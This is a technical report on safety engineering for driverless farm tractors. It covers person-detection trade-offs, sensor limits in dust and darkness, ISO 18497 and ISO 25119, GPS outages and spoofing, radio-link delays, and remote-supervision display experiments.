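Detection software typically gives each possible hazard a score, and the machine stops when the score exceeds a set threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the machine miss fewer people but stop more often for shadows and weeds, and raising it does the reverse. Better sensors or better training of the software can reduce both missed detections and false stops.

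*Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) quantifies a similar trade-off by comparing two ways of detecting people in lidar data for orchard robots. One used only the distance to each point, and the other also used the strength of the echo.

| Lidar data | People detected | False alarms | People missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 642 | 101 | 77 |
| Distance and echo strength | 598 | 11 | 126 |

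Adding echo strength removed nearly nine-tenths of the false alarms, such as when the software mistook a tree trunk and a rubbish bin for people. However, the share of people missed rose from about 11% to 17%. A supervisor would probably prefer the system that uses echo strength because it interrupts less, but it is less safe for people in the orchard.

The two systems did not always miss the same people. A machine that stopped whenever either system detected someone would therefore miss fewer people, but most of the false alarms would remain.

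These counts come from test images, so they don't mean that a robot would hit one person in nine. A moving machine takes many images and may detect a person in one after missing them in the last. Extra images help less when the cause of the miss persists. If a tree trunk hides most of someone's body, the machine may miss them in ten images taken within the same second.

Field results of this kind are scarce for large machines, and Deere does not appear to have published comparable counts for its tillage tractors. A farm considering such a machine should ask for these counts, with false stops and missed detections listed separately. A single accuracy figure can be high simply because most images contain no people.

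When designers have to choose between more false stops and more missed people, they should accept more false stops, since a false stop wastes some time and a missed person could die. But a farm can tolerate only so many. If a tractor stops for a bird every five hours and for a person once in 500 hours, 100 of every 101 stops are false, and the supervisor may start restarting it without looking. As part of its response, Deere has its own staff review doubtful images before they reach the farmer.

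The risk also depends on whether people in the field know that the machine is coming. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (Adam, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a model of a farm robot, its sensors and the people nearby. Designers can use it to compare how much a better, more expensive detector and a more elaborate warning system would each reduce the risk. A horn or flashing light helps only people who can notice it and move away, so it cannot replace detection where someone might be asleep or injured.

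### Dust, darkness, crops and people on the ground

Detection figures from a clear day are of little use for predicting how well a machine will detect people on a dusty night. In its standard, ISO lists 18 typical reasons why a machine may fail to detect a person or detect one too late, including dust, darkness, direct sunlight and bumpy ground that points a sensor at the sky. It also states that no sensing technology works perfectly in all conditions.

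Dust can cause both kinds of error. *Autoware in Construction* (2026) found that dense dust near a lidar can return the strongest echo, so that the dust cloud dominates the image. The software may then report an obstacle that isn't there. Since dust usually gives a faint reading, the researchers proposed deleting faint points that are not part of the ground to reduce false detections. In their example, a mannequin behind the dust gave a stronger reading, so the filter would have kept it.

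Filtering dust out of a laser scanner's image does not reveal what the dust hid. An empty patch in the filtered image could be clear ground, or there could be a person there whom the laser did not reach. The machine should treat any area it cannot see as occupied, and slow down or stop. Radar penetrates dust better than a laser does, but its image is coarser.

Dust also settles on the sensors. *RB-Dust* (2023) used a compressed-air hose to clean the camera lens while photographing dust raised by a disc harrow at about 15 km/h. A driverless tractor has nobody to notice a dirty lens, so it has to detect the dirt itself. *ICRA 2025* (2025), from MIRMI, a robotics institute at the Technical University of Munich, describes a model that detects dirt, raindrops or fog on a tractor's camera. The model was about 98% accurate in predefined scenarios, but the researchers said realistic bad images were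 hard to generate, so its accuracy in a real field could be lower.

Stereo cameras locate objects less accurately in poor light. *Outdoor Characterization and Geometry-Aware Error Modelling of an RGB-D Stereo Camera* recommends larger safety margins or a different detection method when light levels fall. The tested camera also made larger errors toward the sides of its view, and the paper advises against relying on it beyond 35 degrees. Each end of a 69-foot cultivator is about 10.5 metres from the centre line. A person standing in the path of one end, 10.5 metres ahead of the camera, is at 45 degrees, so a single forward-facing camera of that kind would not be enough.

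When Miller described the early tractor, Deere was still adding lights for night work. John Deere's *Getting Started with Autonomous Tillage* now advertises the system for day and night use. A farm should see detection results from darkness as well as daylight before adding night work to the operating domain.

Tall crops can hide a person completely, and the machine can mistake the crop for an obstacle. Lowering the detection threshold would make the machine stop more often for plants without revealing anyone behind them. Thermal cameras can sometimes find a person among leaves, but ISO warns that they may miss someone who is at the same temperature as the surroundings, which could happen on a hot afternoon. Tillage avoids much of this problem because it usually takes place when there is no standing crop, so it is a sensible first job for a driverless tractor.

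A person lying down is harder to detect than one standing up because the body is low, it may look like a ridge of soil, and stubble can cover part of it. Test procedures differ in whether they check for this. Piovaccari and colleagues compare Japanese and French procedures, both of which use a standard obstacle representing a seated person. The Japanese test for tractors treats detecting this obstacle as equivalent to detecting a person. The French procedures include a separate test with a heated, child-sized dummy placed standing, lying along the machine's path, and lying across it.

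The French procedures also test whether the robot detects the standard obstacle in artificial fog and rain, but only while the robot is stationary. As Piovaccari and colleagues describe them, neither country's procedures test whether a moving machine detects a child lying down in dust at night. A buyer can ask the dealer for a demonstration in conditions closer to the farm's own, using a dummy and never a person. The dummy should appear in front of the tractor, behind it and at the ends of the implement.

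A few successful stops are weak evidence that a robot detects obstacles reliably. ARRNet requires at least five repeats of each trial and detection in at least 95% of trials. A robot that misses one obstacle in five would still have about a one-in-three chance of detecting the obstacle in all five repeats. ARRNet's companion *HRI Live Detection Test Procedure* (2025) has testers record distance, angle, lighting and how much of the person is hidden, and report results for each scenario as well as overall. Reporting each scenario separately keeps many easy successes in good light from hiding a failure in the dark. The number of failure-free hours needed is a separate calculation, which belongs with the decision to reduce human supervision.

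### How the machine can notice bad work

A 69-foot cultivator at 10 km/h covers about 21 hectares (52 acres) an hour, so a fault could affect more than 80 hectares between four-hourly checks. Buckel, Dietmuller and Oksanen (2024) say in *Unsupervised Dust Removal Method for Tillage Quality Monitoring in Challenging Agricultural Conditions* that an autonomous tractor has to monitor its tillage to keep the quality constant.

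Three common faults need different sensors and responses:

| Fault | What the machine can measure | What might mislead it | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tillage tool plugged with soil or straw | Pulling force on each part of the tool; camera images of the tool | Heavier soil, which also increases the force | Lift the tool, lower it and measure again; stop if it is still plugged |
| Blocked spray nozzle | Flow through each nozzle | A normal reading for total flow | Stop spraying, mark the place and alert the supervisor |
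| Wrong working depth | Height of the frame above the soil; force on the wheels that set the depth | Straw on the surface or wheels that sink | Slow down or adjust the tool; stop if the depth is still wrong |

Comparing the pulling force on each side of a tool helps detect a plug, because heavy soil tends to raise the force across the whole width, while a plug raises it in one place. A camera may also show soil piling up in front of the tool, if dust doesn't hide it. Buckel and colleagues worked on removing the dust from such images. This is reasonable for judging soil but riskier for detecting people, because software that fills in a hidden part of an image might fill it with empty ground.

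A blocked nozzle is easy to miss because the sprayer's control loop can compensate for it. A 36-metre boom with a nozzle every half metre has 72 nozzles. If one blocks, the total flow drops by about 1.4%, and a controller that holds the total flow constant raises the pressure until the other 71 nozzles make up the difference. The main flow reading returns to normal, but one strip of the crop gets no spray. Only a sensor at each nozzle, or a camera that captures each spray pattern, identifies the fault reliably.

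Working depth is difficult to measure directly. A sensor on the hydraulic cylinder measures how far the machine has lowered the tool, but if the wheels sink into soft ground, the tool goes deeper without changing the reading. A sensor that measures down to the surface may detect the top of the straw instead of the soil, which makes the reading deeper than the real depth. Someone should dig in a few places at the start of each field and compare the real depth with the reading.

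Pottinger corrected his planter's depth by slowing down. A machine with a reliable depth measurement could have done the same by itself, within a speed range he had approved. If slowing down didn't correct the depth, the machine should have stopped and alerted him. It should also have recorded where the depth was wrong, because even a corrected fault may leave a badly planted strip.

Deere's system leaves some of this checking to the farmer. AgriNews (2025) quotes a Deere manager saying that farmers can watch the machine through its cameras and adjust the tool or the speed remotely. This helps a supervisor who has already noticed a problem, but it doesn't replace automatic detection, because supervisors don't watch a cultivator all night.

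### What ISO 18497 and ISO 25119 ask of a designer

The ISO standard for automated farm machinery, ISO 18497:2024, has four parts. Part 1 covers general machine design, part 2 covers protection against hitting people and obstacles, part 3 covers the zones where machines may work, and part 4 covers how to verify all this.

Under part 2, the designer begins with a risk assessment. If contact with a person or obstacle is a significant hazard and the machine uses an obstacle protection system to reduce it, the designer has to guard against the system failing to detect something, detecting it late, misclassifying it or getting its position wrong. Other clauses cover operational limits, monitoring, and faults and failures. The manufacturer also has to tell users about the remaining risks.

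Another requirement is to restrict adjustments that would take the protection system outside the manufacturer's limits. A farmer whose tractor has needlessly stopped for weeds twenty times in a day has good reason to want a less sensitive setting, but can't easily tell how many more people the machine would then fail to detect.

Part 2 sets out principles and leaves detailed requirements to standards for particular kinds of machine. A buyer therefore can't tell from a claim that a tractor "follows ISO 18497" how often it detects a child at 20 metres in the dark. The standard also doesn't apply to machinery made before its publication in July 2024. Deere's upgrade fits tractors several years older than that, so a buyer converting one should ask whether the manufacturer has applied the standard anyway. Shutske notes in *Autonomous Agricultural Tractors* that design standards are voluntary but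 that plaintiffs often turn to them early in a lawsuit.

ISO 25119 covers a different problem, the reliability of the control systems on which safety depends. Its four parts follow a system from the first concept through hardware and software development to production, operation and later modification. It addresses faults such as a broken camera cable or a frozen processor. A safe machine also needs the principles in ISO 18497-2, because the software can classify a child lying in the stubble as soil even when every component works correctly.

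Suppose the vision computer sends a stop request only when it detects an obstacle. If the computer freezes, it sends nothing, and the tractor could keep driving as if the way were clear. In a safer design, the computer sends a new "clear" message several times a second, and the tractor stops if the messages stop.

The reliability ISO 25119 requires of a function depends on how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and how likely it is that someone could still avoid the harm. From these factors, the designer derives a required performance level, from *a* (the least demanding) to *e*. On a conventional tractor, a driver who feels the automatic steering fail can brake, which makes harm easier to avoid. When the cab is empty, the designer can't count on a driver's reaction, so the same steering or braking function may need a higher level.

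## Keeping position, sensor data and the radio link reliable

A tractor can handle a frozen vision computer if it is designed to stop when data from the computer no longer arrives. Wrong data that keeps arriving is harder to handle. A supervisor in a farmhouse has the same problem, because they know only what the machine's sensors measure and its radio link delivers.

Information is reliable if it is correct, recent and complete, and if the system flags it when it is doubtful. Suppose a sprayer's screen shows how much is left in the tank. If the sensor cable breaks and the screen goes blank, the value is missing. If the link drops and the screen still shows 1,200 litres, which was correct twenty minutes ago, the value is stale. If the float jams at 1,200 litres, the value is wrong but looks normal, because the reading is recent and well within the usual range.

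The jammed float is the most dangerous of these faults because nothing prompts anyone to check. A supervisor who sees a blank screen will phone someone, and can easily spot a stale reading if the screen shows when it was taken. With a jammed float, the supervisor may trust the reading until the tank is dry and several hectares have gone unsprayed.

### How correction signals work

A satellite receiver calculates its position from the time signals take to arrive from several satellites. Most farm receivers use GPS, the American system, along with others. The upper atmosphere delays the signals by varying amounts, which can make the calculated position wrong by metres. A reference station at a precisely known location measures this error, and a correction service sends it to the tractor, which can then steer to within about 2 centimetres.

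The correction can reach the tractor by radio from a nearby base station, over the mobile phone network or through a communications satellite. Griffin, Knipp and colleagues (2025) explain in *Impact of the Gannon Storm on corn production across the Midwestern USA* that the most demanding jobs need a type of correction called RTK (real-time kinematic), which usually relies on base stations. Planting is often one of these jobs, because the machines that spray and harvest later have to find the same rows.

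Accurate steering therefore depends on both the positioning satellites and the corrections, and either can fail while the other works.

### April 2023: the corrections disappear

On 17 April 2023, an Inmarsat communications satellite went offline after losing part of its power. It carried GPS correction signals for eastern Australia, where farmers in three states were about to sow more than nine million hectares of winter crops. The outage lasted 45 hours, according to The Land's *Inmarsat satellite failure*. GPS worked throughout, and growers in Western Australia and South Australia reported no trouble.

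SouthPAN, a correction service run by the Australian and New Zealand governments, depended on the same satellite and took longer to recover. *SouthPAN Outage Highlights Need for Redundancy Services* (Space and Defense, 2023) describes a five-day outage. *SouthPAN services have been restored* (Spatial Source, 2023) reports that the service returned in both countries on 21 April.

Steering by hand did not always solve the problem. Tim Neale of the Australian company DataFarming told a webinar that the failure also stopped some rate controllers, the devices that set the flow of seed and fertiliser. A farmer could drive straight, he said, "but no seed or fertiliser was coming out." A driverless planter has the same weakness because its steering and its implement both need position data.

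Growers with their own RTK equipment carried on as normal. Others switched to uncorrected positioning, steered by hand or followed permanent wheel tracks. (Manufacturers call the uncorrected mode "autonomous", but the term doesn't mean driverless here.) A supervisor in an office can't steer by hand, so a driverless machine needs its fallback in place beforehand. A base station is one option, but Darren Walford of the positioning company Trimble said that a broken one can be out for days or weeks, while faults in satellite corrections usually last minutes or hours.

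Eastern Australia had been without a spare satellite since Inmarsat retired one in 2020, and the replacement was in orbit but not yet in service. Few farmers could have known that, so a buyer should ask the dealer how many independent routes the corrections can take to the tractor, and whether it switches between them automatically.

### May 2024: the corrections are wrong

The solar storm that began on 10 May 2024 was the strongest in about 20 years, and it reached the American Midwest during corn planting. Boston University researchers measured its effect using nearly 100 fixed ground receivers, so any apparent movement was an error. They found errors of up to 70 metres in the central states, as *May 2024 solar storm cost $500 million in damages to farmers* (2025) reports. The worst disruption lasted about six hours, but conditions stayed unsettled for up to two days. Farmers told researchers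 that their tractors had veered 10 to 20 metres off course or lost their position altogether, according to UCAR's *Space weather impacts on GPS extend to polar regions*.

LandMark Implement, a John Deere dealer in Nebraska and Kansas, texted its customers about a geomagnetic storm throughout the weekend. Precision Farming Dealer's *Geomagnetic Storms Affect GPS Signals, Deere Dealer Warns Customers* reproduces the messages. On Friday evening the dealer advised turning off RTK, which farmers buy for its accuracy but which was performing worse than cheaper systems. The storm had disturbed the base stations' corrections, which were making machines shift suddenly and change heading.

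Corn rows are commonly 30 inches apart, but one planter left only 10 inches between two neighbouring passes. Its receiver had the wrong position but showed a PDOP of 1.1, which would normally mean good accuracy. PDOP measures how well the satellites are spread across the sky, not whether their signals are disturbed. NSF's *Space weather impacts on GPS extend to polar regions* also reports large errors even where receivers had enough satellites. A driver could look back and see the narrow gap, but a remote supervisor relying on PDOP would have let the tractor continue.

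LandMark also warned that, because of the position errors, crop rows would not match the stored guidance lines for months after the storm, so sprayers and harvesters could follow the wrong path. A farm in this situation should mark the field's planting map as doubtful and have a person drive the machine for the next job there.

Newer receivers performed better in the solar storm, though accounts differ on how much better. John Deere's *Older GPS Receivers Disrupted by Solar Storm* describes the company's latest models as tracking about 40 satellites, discarding the disturbed signals and still steering to within an inch. LandMark, a dealer writing during the storm, found that they lost accuracy too, and its account is the safer one to plan around.

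Griffin's group estimated that the May 10 GPS outage led to between $70 million and $1.7 billion in lost corn across 12 Midwestern states. The range is wide because they had to assume how many farms stopped planting and how much the delay reduced yields. A typical Illinois farm that depended on satellite guidance lost $12,000 to $17,000. Griffin (2024) explains in *How Will the GPS Outage on May 10 Affect US Farm Profitability?* that such farms could not carry on without guidance because it had let them buy wider planters that lacked the arms that mark the next pass in the soil.

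### Storms and jamming in 2025 and 2026

Another solar storm in November 2025 caused GPS errors of more than 10 metres in parts of the United States, ScienceAlert's *A Solar Storm Caused GPS Chaos Across The US* reported. It came after the planting season, but researchers warned that farm losses could have reached hundreds of millions of dollars if it had struck in spring, according to RNTF's *November 2025 geomagnetic superstorm 30 ft GPS errors (farming impacts)* (2026).

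An error of that size would make a geofence ineffective. The example tractor, travelling at 20 km/h, needed a margin of at least 10.5 metres to stop before the boundary. With a position error of 10 metres, the computer could calculate that the tractor was safely inside the field when its front wheels were almost at the ditch.

People also disrupt positioning on purpose. Jamming blocks the satellite signals with radio noise, so the receiver can't work out its position. Spoofing replaces them with false signals that produce a wrong but normal-looking position. Gov.pl's *When GPS lies* (2026) calls spoofing the most insidious form of interference because devices go on working with false data. Polish rental scooters have braked abruptly in permitted areas because their computers placed them in a restricted zone. The same error could stop a tractor in the middle of a field or keep it from stopping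 at the edge.

A monitoring station in Gdansk recorded hours of GPS interference on 70% of days in May and June 2026, according to China Daily's *Positioning service fails in Poland as GPS jams* (2026). Euronews' *Phones, drones and ships running blind as GPS malfunctions across Poland* (2026) notes that several Baltic and Nordic countries have reported a several-fold increase in incidents. These figures don't measure how often tractors stopped, and interference that disrupts aircraft often doesn't reach a field. *Interference affecting mobile communications and satellite navigation services continues in Finland* (2026), by the Finnish communications authority Traficom, explains that terrain, vegetation and buildings quickly weaken interference. Traficom expects disruption at ground level only very close to the eastern border and on the eastern part of the Gulf of Finland coast. Consistent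 with this, Agriland's *Finnish farmers and foresters suffer GPS disruption* describes tractor positioning failing in the country's south-east.

Interference near that border also disrupts mobile phone networks, causing dropped calls and failed connections. A farm there could lose the tractor's position and the link to its supervisor on the same day, so it shouldn't rely on the supervisor to take over when positioning fails.

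Jamming can also be local. Agriland mentions small devices that hide a vehicle's location and disrupt other receivers up to several hundred metres away, far enough to reach a field from a road.

### Video delay and rural coverage

The link carries alerts and video to the supervisor and commands back to the machine. In 2021, Green and colleagues at the University of Manitoba measured how long video took to arrive. They mounted a small computer on a riding mower, stamped the time on each frame, and compared that time with the clock on a laptop 200 to 600 metres away. They tested a mobile phone connection and a direct radio link, at three resolutions and four sites.

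Mann and colleagues report that the delay was usually below 300 milliseconds. The phone connection was faster than the radio where the signal was strong. But at one site with poor coverage, the phone video arrived up to 86 seconds late, and a tractor at 10 km/h travels about 240 metres in that time.

Long delays build up when the camera produces video faster than the link can carry it. Frames wait in a queue, and if the connection resends every lost frame, all the frames behind it are held up. The picture may still move, so it looks live. Supervision software should drop old frames and lower the resolution when the link is weak, because a coarse but current picture is more useful than a sharp one that is a minute old.

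The experiment is several years old and tested distances typical of a supervisor at the field edge, but signal coverage is still a problem. Nunoo (2025), in *Assessment of Interface for Remote Supervision of Autonomous Agricultural Machines*, lists weak phone signals among the remaining obstacles to remote supervision. John Deere's *No Signal?* describes a crew that drives three or four miles down the road to reload the record of where it has already worked. The crew's business has been testing satellite links with Deere and has seen improvements over the last couple of years. Because this is a manufacturer's account of its own product, a farm should still test the link in its own fields.

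Satellite links also differ in delay. A signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up to a satellite 36,000 kilometres high and back down, so sending a picture to the supervisor and a command back to the machine takes about half a second in travel time alone. The travel time is a few thousandths of a second through a satellite a few hundred kilometres up. Trees can block both kinds of satellite link.

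Driving the field with the machine's own antenna and recording the signal, including in hollows and beside woods, is much better than relying on a coverage map. The test is worth repeating when the crop is tall.

### A delay budget from camera to command

A delay budget lists every step between an event in front of the camera and the machine's response. The figures below are illustrative and apply to a supervisor who is already watching the screen. With a good link, they add up to the five seconds used earlier for stopping distances.

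| Step | Good link (seconds) | Weak link (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Camera captures the image | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Video travels to the supervisor, including compression | 0.30 | 3.00 |
| Screen displays it | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Supervisor notices, understands, decides and presses a button | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Command travels to the machine | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| Machine checks the command and starts to brake | 0.40 | 0.40 |
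| **Total** | **5.00** | **9.50** |
| **Distance covered at 10 km/h** | **13.9 m** | **26.4 m** |

With a good link, the person accounts for four-fifths of the delay. Even a perfect link would save only half a second, so paying for a faster one would achieve little.

Delay can be dangerous when the supervisor allows a machine to move, although a late stop command does little harm in an open field. If the camera views that Pottinger checked before each crossing had been 86 seconds old, someone could have walked up to the tractor in the meantime. Each start command should therefore carry the time stamp of the picture the supervisor relied on, so that the machine can reject the command if the picture is more than, say, ten seconds old. The machine should still check the way ahead with its own sensors.

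### Four defences, in order

**Time stamps** come first because the other defences depend on knowing how old a reading is. The stamp should give the time of measurement, since a message that spent a minute in a queue would otherwise look new. The screen can then show each reading's age and grey it out past a set limit. This works only if the clocks at both ends agree, and many devices set theirs by satellite. According to Gov.pl, interference disrupted the devices that record truck drivers' hours and left some drivers unable to continue. A tractor therefore needs a clock that stays accurate when the satellite signal is lost.

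**A "still alive" signal** checks the radio link in the same way that the repeated "clear" message checks the vision computer. The machine and the supervisor's phone or computer send each other a message, say, once a second, and each responds by itself if nothing arrives within a set time, called the timeout. A tractor that has lost its link can't report the loss, so the supervisor's device has to raise the alarm. No alarm then means that the machine is in contact. The message should come from the program that runs the job, because a modem may go on answering after that program has crashed.

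At 10 km/h, a tractor that waits three seconds before responding to a lost radio link travels just over 8 metres in that time. This timeout might suit a machine that someone is steering remotely. On a tractor that detects people by itself, it would mainly cause a false stop in every hollow with poor reception. Such a tractor could alert the supervisor after 30 seconds and keep working for several minutes before it stops.

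**A second sensor for each critical value** can reveal a wrong value that looks normal, if the two sensors are unlikely to fail for the same reason. Two satellite receivers on one cab roof could easily have gone wrong together in May 2024. Wheel sensors and a gyroscope measure movement without satellites. If the satellite position jumps 10 metres in a second while the wheels have covered less than 3, one of the measurements is wrong.

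Wheel sensors drift, though. An error of 1% adds up to 5 metres over a 500-metre row, so the sensors would catch a sudden jump in position but not a row gap that has shrunk by 20 inches. A camera that measures the distance to the previous row could catch that. A flow meter could detect the sprayer's jammed float. If 600 litres have gone through the nozzles and the tank reading hasn't changed, the float is probably stuck.

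When two sensors disagree, either could be wrong, so the system should mark the value as doubtful and respond as if it were missing. In a survey that Mann's group summarises, at least three-quarters of farmers wanted a warning when the GPS signal is lost. That warning would not go off if the tractor still had a position, even a wrong one, so the supervisor also needs a warning when position sources disagree.

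Griffin stresses the need to tell a hardware fault from a solar storm. Before sending someone to repair the receiver, the supervisor should check for a storm or ask a neighbour whether other machines have the same trouble.

**A planned response to each loss** comes last, and it should depend on what still works. EU machinery law also covers failure of the communication link. For a planting tractor at stage 4, a reasonable plan might be:

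| What fails | Response |
|---|---|
| Correction signal, with rough position remaining | Stop planting and alert the supervisor |
| All positioning, or position sources that disagree | Stop at once, because the geofence no longer works |
| Obstacle sensors | Stop at once |
| Seed or depth sensor | Stop planting and alert the supervisor |
| Link to the supervisor | Continue up to a time limit, then stop where someone can easily reach the machine |

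The time limit in the last row depends on the duties the farm has given the supervisor. If the supervisor's only task is to check the seed every four hours, losing the link for ten minutes does no harm. If the supervisor has to judge spray drift from the video, the machine should stop spraying as soon as the video is out of date.

A machine that stops too readily also loses working time. If Pottinger's planter lost its link at one in the morning and stood still until six, it would plant about 34 fewer acres.

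### When stopping does harm

Standing still is usually the safe state, but not on a railway crossing. A tractor and implement 15 metres long need 9 seconds to clear a 10-metre crossing at 10 km/h. If the link fails after they have entered, a rule to stop on loss of link could leave them on the rails. The machine should check the link, its position and the space beyond the tracks before it enters, and once on the crossing it should keep going if the link alone fails. It still has to stop for a person in front of it, and a breakdown could leave it on the rails anyway. Most farms would do better to keep railway crossings out of the operating domain and have a person drive across.

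Stopping halfway through spraying can damage the crop or waste chemical. The nozzles have to close as the sprayer slows, or the ground under the boom gets an overdose. The machine also has to record exactly where they closed, because an error of a metre on restarting leaves a strip with a double dose or none. Some mixtures settle unless stirred, so the tank's agitator may need to keep running during the stop.

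If the sprayer has lost only its link, it may be better for it to finish the pass. At 10 km/h, finishing a 500-metre pass takes at most three minutes and brings the machine to the field edge, where someone can reach it without trampling the crop. If the sprayer loses its position mid-pass, it should close the nozzles and stop, because it can no longer determine whether it is treating the right ground.

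Farmers can find these cases by considering what would happen if the machine stood for an hour on each stretch of the route. If there is time to choose another place, the machine should not stop on soft ground, in a gateway that other machines need, or over dry straw while its engine is hot.

### Tampering with the link or the software

Someone who breaks into the system can cause the same faults deliberately. Morrison (2026), in *After the freezer hacks*, reports that attacks on supermarket refrigeration across Europe have raised concern about connected farm equipment. Experts warn of threats including ransomware, which locks computers until the owner pays, and the theft of GPS equipment. An attack would do the most damage if it came at a critical time of year or hit technology that many farms share.

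Defences against ordinary faults only partly protect against attacks, because an attacker who controls the tractor's computer can forge time stamps and make two sensors appear to agree. The manufacturer should therefore ensure the machine accepts only authenticated commands and software updates, and that nobody can switch off its obstacle detection over the radio link. The farm should give each supervisor a separate account, require two-step login, and close an employee's account on the day that person leaves.

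## Choosing what the remote supervisor sees and how warnings are given

A supervisor may overlook correct, recent information while monitoring a dozen readings and several camera views and also answering the phone or mixing the next tank of chemical. What they notice depends partly on what the display shows and how it gives warnings. Researchers at the University of Manitoba have tested these choices in a series of experiments on remotely supervising a sprayer.

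### Watching dials and video at the same time

In *Determining the Importance of Real-Time Visual Information for the Remote Supervision*, Panfilov (2017) expected live video to help supervisors notice faults. Seventeen volunteers, five of them with farming experience, sat in front of two screens. The left one showed footage from four cameras on a small sprayer and the tractor pulling it. The right one showed a map of the field and indicators, including ones for speed, boom height, tank level and each nozzle.

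Each volunteer watched 24 clips of about two minutes, half with video and half with the indicators alone, and marked every fault on a paper form. Each clip contained five or six faults, such as a closed nozzle or a boom at the wrong height.

The volunteers got 93.3% of their answers right with the indicators alone, but 84.2% when the video was also on. (The second figure appears to leave out faults that only the video showed.) Accuracy fell most on the small dials for readings such as fuel level and pump pressure, from 84.9% to 71.9%. It hardly changed for blocked nozzles, at 97% without video and 96% with it.

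Eye tracking showed that the volunteers at first divided their time about equally between the two screens, but by the end spent almost 70% of it looking at the indicators. Even so, all 17 said a supervisor should have video, and 14 wanted it on demand. Fourteen said video had helped them detect faults, although their scores were lower with it on. The volunteers' preferences were therefore a poor guide to which display worked best.

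### Where to point the camera

*The influence of camera placement on the situation awareness* (Folorunsho, 2021) compared three camera heights (1.5, 1.75 and 2 metres) and three downward tilts (20, 30 and 40 degrees). An all-terrain vehicle carried the camera over bare soil at 5 km/h. Twenty-one students and five experienced sprayer operators watched pairs of clips side by side and chose the view they preferred. They then watched clips of painted frisbees lying on the soil and rated how hard it was to spot the frisbees and make out the shapes on them.

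Viewers clearly preferred a tilt of 30 degrees. On a scale from 1 (easy) to 4 (hard), they rated the difficulty of spotting the frisbees at 1.2 on average with that tilt, compared with 1.8 at 20 degrees and 2.7 at 40 degrees. The thesis concludes that tilt made no significant difference to these ratings, but its statistical tables show that it did. The ratings measure only how hard the task felt, and nobody counted the frisbees that viewers missed.

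The recommended height of 1.5 metres has weaker support. It ranked first when Folorunsho averaged the preferences over all three tilts, but when viewers compared 1.5 and 2 metres, both at 30 degrees, 88% chose 2 metres. A farm could reasonably start with a 30-degree tilt and try several heights.

Tilt matters partly because it changes how fast the ground rolls down the screen, which researchers call image velocity:

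image velocity = height of the picture on the screen × machine speed ÷ length of ground in view

A steeply tilted camera shows a short strip of ground, so the picture moves quickly and the viewer has less time to recognise anything. At 20 km/h, the picture would move four times as fast as in these clips. Raising the camera or tilting it less brings more ground into view and slows the picture, though distant objects look smaller. Film shot at working speed is a sensible basis for choosing the camera position.

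### What video of the boom added

Nunoo compared displays with and without video again in 2025. Twenty participants with no farming experience each supervised a simulated sprayer in two ten-minute trials, with eight staged faults per trial. The main screen showed indicators, a notification bar and the view ahead of the tractor in both trials. In one trial, two more screens showed the left and right booms. Participants clicked as soon as they noticed a fault and then chose its name from a list.

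| Measure | With boom video | Without boom video |
|---|---|---|
| Faults identified correctly | 150 of 160 (94%) | 126 of 160 (79%) |
| Average response time | 3.00 seconds | 2.86 seconds |
| Usability score out of 100 | 80 | 64 |

The usability score comes from a standard ten-item questionnaire on which a score above 68 counts as above average. The small difference in response time was not statistically significant. The thesis's conclusion describes responses with video as faster, but on average they were slightly slower.

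The improvement in accuracy is large but a little less certain than the thesis's statistics suggest, because the test treated all 320 answers as independent. They came from only 20 people, so one confused participant could have contributed several of the errors.

### Why video hurt in one experiment and helped in another

Panfilov's volunteers did worse with video and Nunoo's did better, but the two groups had different tasks. Panfilov's volunteers had to scan dials for a needle in a red zone, with a new fault about every 22 seconds. Each glance at the four camera views left less time for the dials. In Nunoo's later experiment, an indicator turned red when something went wrong, so participants had much less searching to do. With about 75 seconds between faults, they also had time to look at the boom before naming the problem.

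The starting scores also differed. The 2017 volunteers scored 93% without video, which left little room for improvement. The 2025 participants started at 79%, and they always had some video because the forward view stayed on throughout.

Video therefore seems to hinder people while they search for a fault, but help once something else has alerted them to it. Neither experiment tested this directly. A better test would use the same indicators throughout and open the relevant camera view only when an alert arrives. Most participants wanted something similar, with 82% in the first experiment and 75% in the second preferring video on demand.

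### When the sensor is wrong

A common reason for keeping a camera is that it can reveal a fault when a sensor fails. Panfilov tested this by showing some faults on the video while the indicators stayed normal. The volunteers knew this could happen but caught only 14.7% of these faults.

| Fault visible only on video | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Blocked nozzle | 35.3% |
| Wrong speed | 27% |
| Wrong boom height | 2.7% |
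| Sprayer off its path | 0% |

One volunteer found speed, path and boom height hard to judge because the cameras were moving. A camera fixed to the boom rises with it, so the picture changes very little. A marked rod hanging from the boom in view of the camera might help, but nobody tried one in these experiments. Nunoo's results don't show how useful video is when a sensor fails, because every fault in that experiment also appeared on the indicators.

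A farm shouldn't count on a supervisor to notice a failed sensor just because a video window is open. The supervisor is more likely to notice the failure when checking for something specific. For example, they could open the boom view at each refill and compare every spray pattern with its nozzle icon. Boom height and position need a second sensor, since people could hardly judge them from the video.

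### Warnings by sight, sound and vibration

Nobody can watch a display all day, so a warning has to make the supervisor look. Edet and Mann tested seven kinds of warning, using sight, sound and vibration alone and in combination. They simulated supervision in the field, close to it, in a farm office and off the farm. According to the summary in Ezeagba (2025), in *Assessment of Warning Modalities for Remotely Supervised Autonomous Agricultural Machines*, an on-screen warning with vibration brought the fastest responses where there was tractor noise.

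*Perception of bimodal warning cues during remote supervision of autonomous agricultural machines* (Ezeagba, Glazebrook and Mann, 2025) compared two of these combinations. The 25 participants, 14 of whom had farming experience, sat in a tractor cab in a laboratory. They used one screen to search the internet for answers to farming questions while a simulated sprayer ran on another just below it. When a fault occurred, an alert appeared on the lower screen together with either a sound or a vibration on the wrist, and the participant pressed a button. Each participant completed the task both in a quiet cab and with a recording of a combine playing at 78 decibels.

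Ezeagba and colleagues concluded that vibration brought faster responses than sound in the quiet cab, but that the two did not differ significantly in noise. The average response times in the thesis make this hard to accept:

| Setting | On-screen alert with vibration | On-screen alert with sound |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet cab | 2.464 seconds | 2.498 seconds |
| Tractor noise | 2.452 seconds | 2.488 seconds |

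Vibration's advantage was practically the same in quiet (34 milliseconds) and in noise (36 milliseconds). It is also too small to matter, because a tractor at 10 km/h covers only about 10 centimetres in that time.

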